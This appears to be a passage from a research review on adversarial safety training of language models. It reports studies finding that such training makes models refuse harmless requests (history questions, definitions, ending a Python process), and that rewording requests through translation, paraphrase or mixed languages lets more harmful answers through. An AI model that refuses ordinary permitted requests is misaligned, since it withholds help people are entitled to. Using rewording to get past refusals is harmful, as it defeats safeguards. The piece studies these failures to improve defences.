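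In the retest, compliance fell further, from 80% to 42% on Llama and from 84% to 50% on Qwen. Before DAT, Qwen refused none of the 25 harmless questions about historical events, and afterwards it refused 56% of them. Its refusals of harmless questions that asked for definitions rose from 0% to 76%. If the DAT model turned out to refuse harmful requests in the past tense, this might be because it had become more likely to refuse questions about history in general.

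Part of the problem comes from the training objective, which rewards the model for refusing harmful prompts, even under attack, and for behaving normally in ordinary conversations. Few ordinary conversations mention killing or theft, so a model can do well on both by refusing anything that sounds dangerous.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that the harmless examples used in adversarial training greatly affect how many prompts a model will still answer. Their method trains a model to respond to an attack as it would to the plain request. After one round of this training, Llama answered 76% of XSTest prompts if the training included ordinary conversations and none if it did not. For a longer run, they replaced half of the ordinary prompts with harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, but Llama's compliance still fell to 44%. The corresponding Qwen model answered only 31%. For example,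 it said that ending a Python process was inappropriate, then gave the commands for doing so.

Scores on knowledge tests can miss this damage completely. The same Qwen model scored 78.2% on MMLU, compared with 78.9% before training.

Over-refusal does not always rise this much. Obidov and colleagues compared their AttentionSwitch add-on with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on the same 30 examples. Llama 3.1 rejected 98.7% of attacks with full fine-tuning and 99.6% with the add-on, so rejection rates alone would have made the two defences look almost equally good. But the fully fine-tuned model answered only 4.4% of ordinary harmless requests, while the model with the add-on answered 98%. The add-on did increase refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful, from 7.6% to 13.2%.

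Developers of commercial models face the same trade-off. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than the previous generation but refused a wide variety of harmless requests. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer of them. Google warns that this can affect automated safety scores, but says its staff checked the apparent losses in safety and found mostly false alarms or minor violations.

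### Measuring both errors on the same kinds of change

Zhou and colleagues measured missing refusals and over-refusals under the same natural changes. They rewrote each request, including XSTest's harmless prompts, as a Chinese translation, a paraphrase, English with Chinese phrases mixed in, and an indirect question. They wrote all the versions in advance and sent identical text to every model, so no version was optimized against a particular model.

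No single change was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer harmful answers. But different requests got through in different forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 14.9% of requests in their original wording and to 27.8% in at least one of the five versions. The table shows how often a model handled the original correctly but made a mistake on at least one rewrite:

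| Model | New harmful answers | New refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2% | 18.0% |

Five versions give a model more chances to fail than one, so Zhou and colleagues also sent two of the models the original wording five times. Repeating the original produced no new harmful answers, so the rewording caused the extra failures. Their settings kept random variation low, though, and an ordinary chatbot would probably vary more.

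Rewording caused errors in both directions at broadly similar rates, which looks more like general sensitivity to wording than a consistent weakening of refusal. However, the harmful and harmless prompts covered different topics, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Three of the four changes also relied on the same translation software.

Zhou and colleagues did not compare models before and after adversarial training, but their design could test whether DAT protects against natural changes in input, as its developers hope. Researchers could give Llama 3 8B, with and without DAT, the same harmful requests in the past tense and in several low-resource languages, and harmless questions on the same topics in the same forms. If DAT made the model refuse more of the harmful requests but no more of the harmless ones, the training would have generalized to natural changes. If the model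 refused more of both, DAT would only have made it more cautious.
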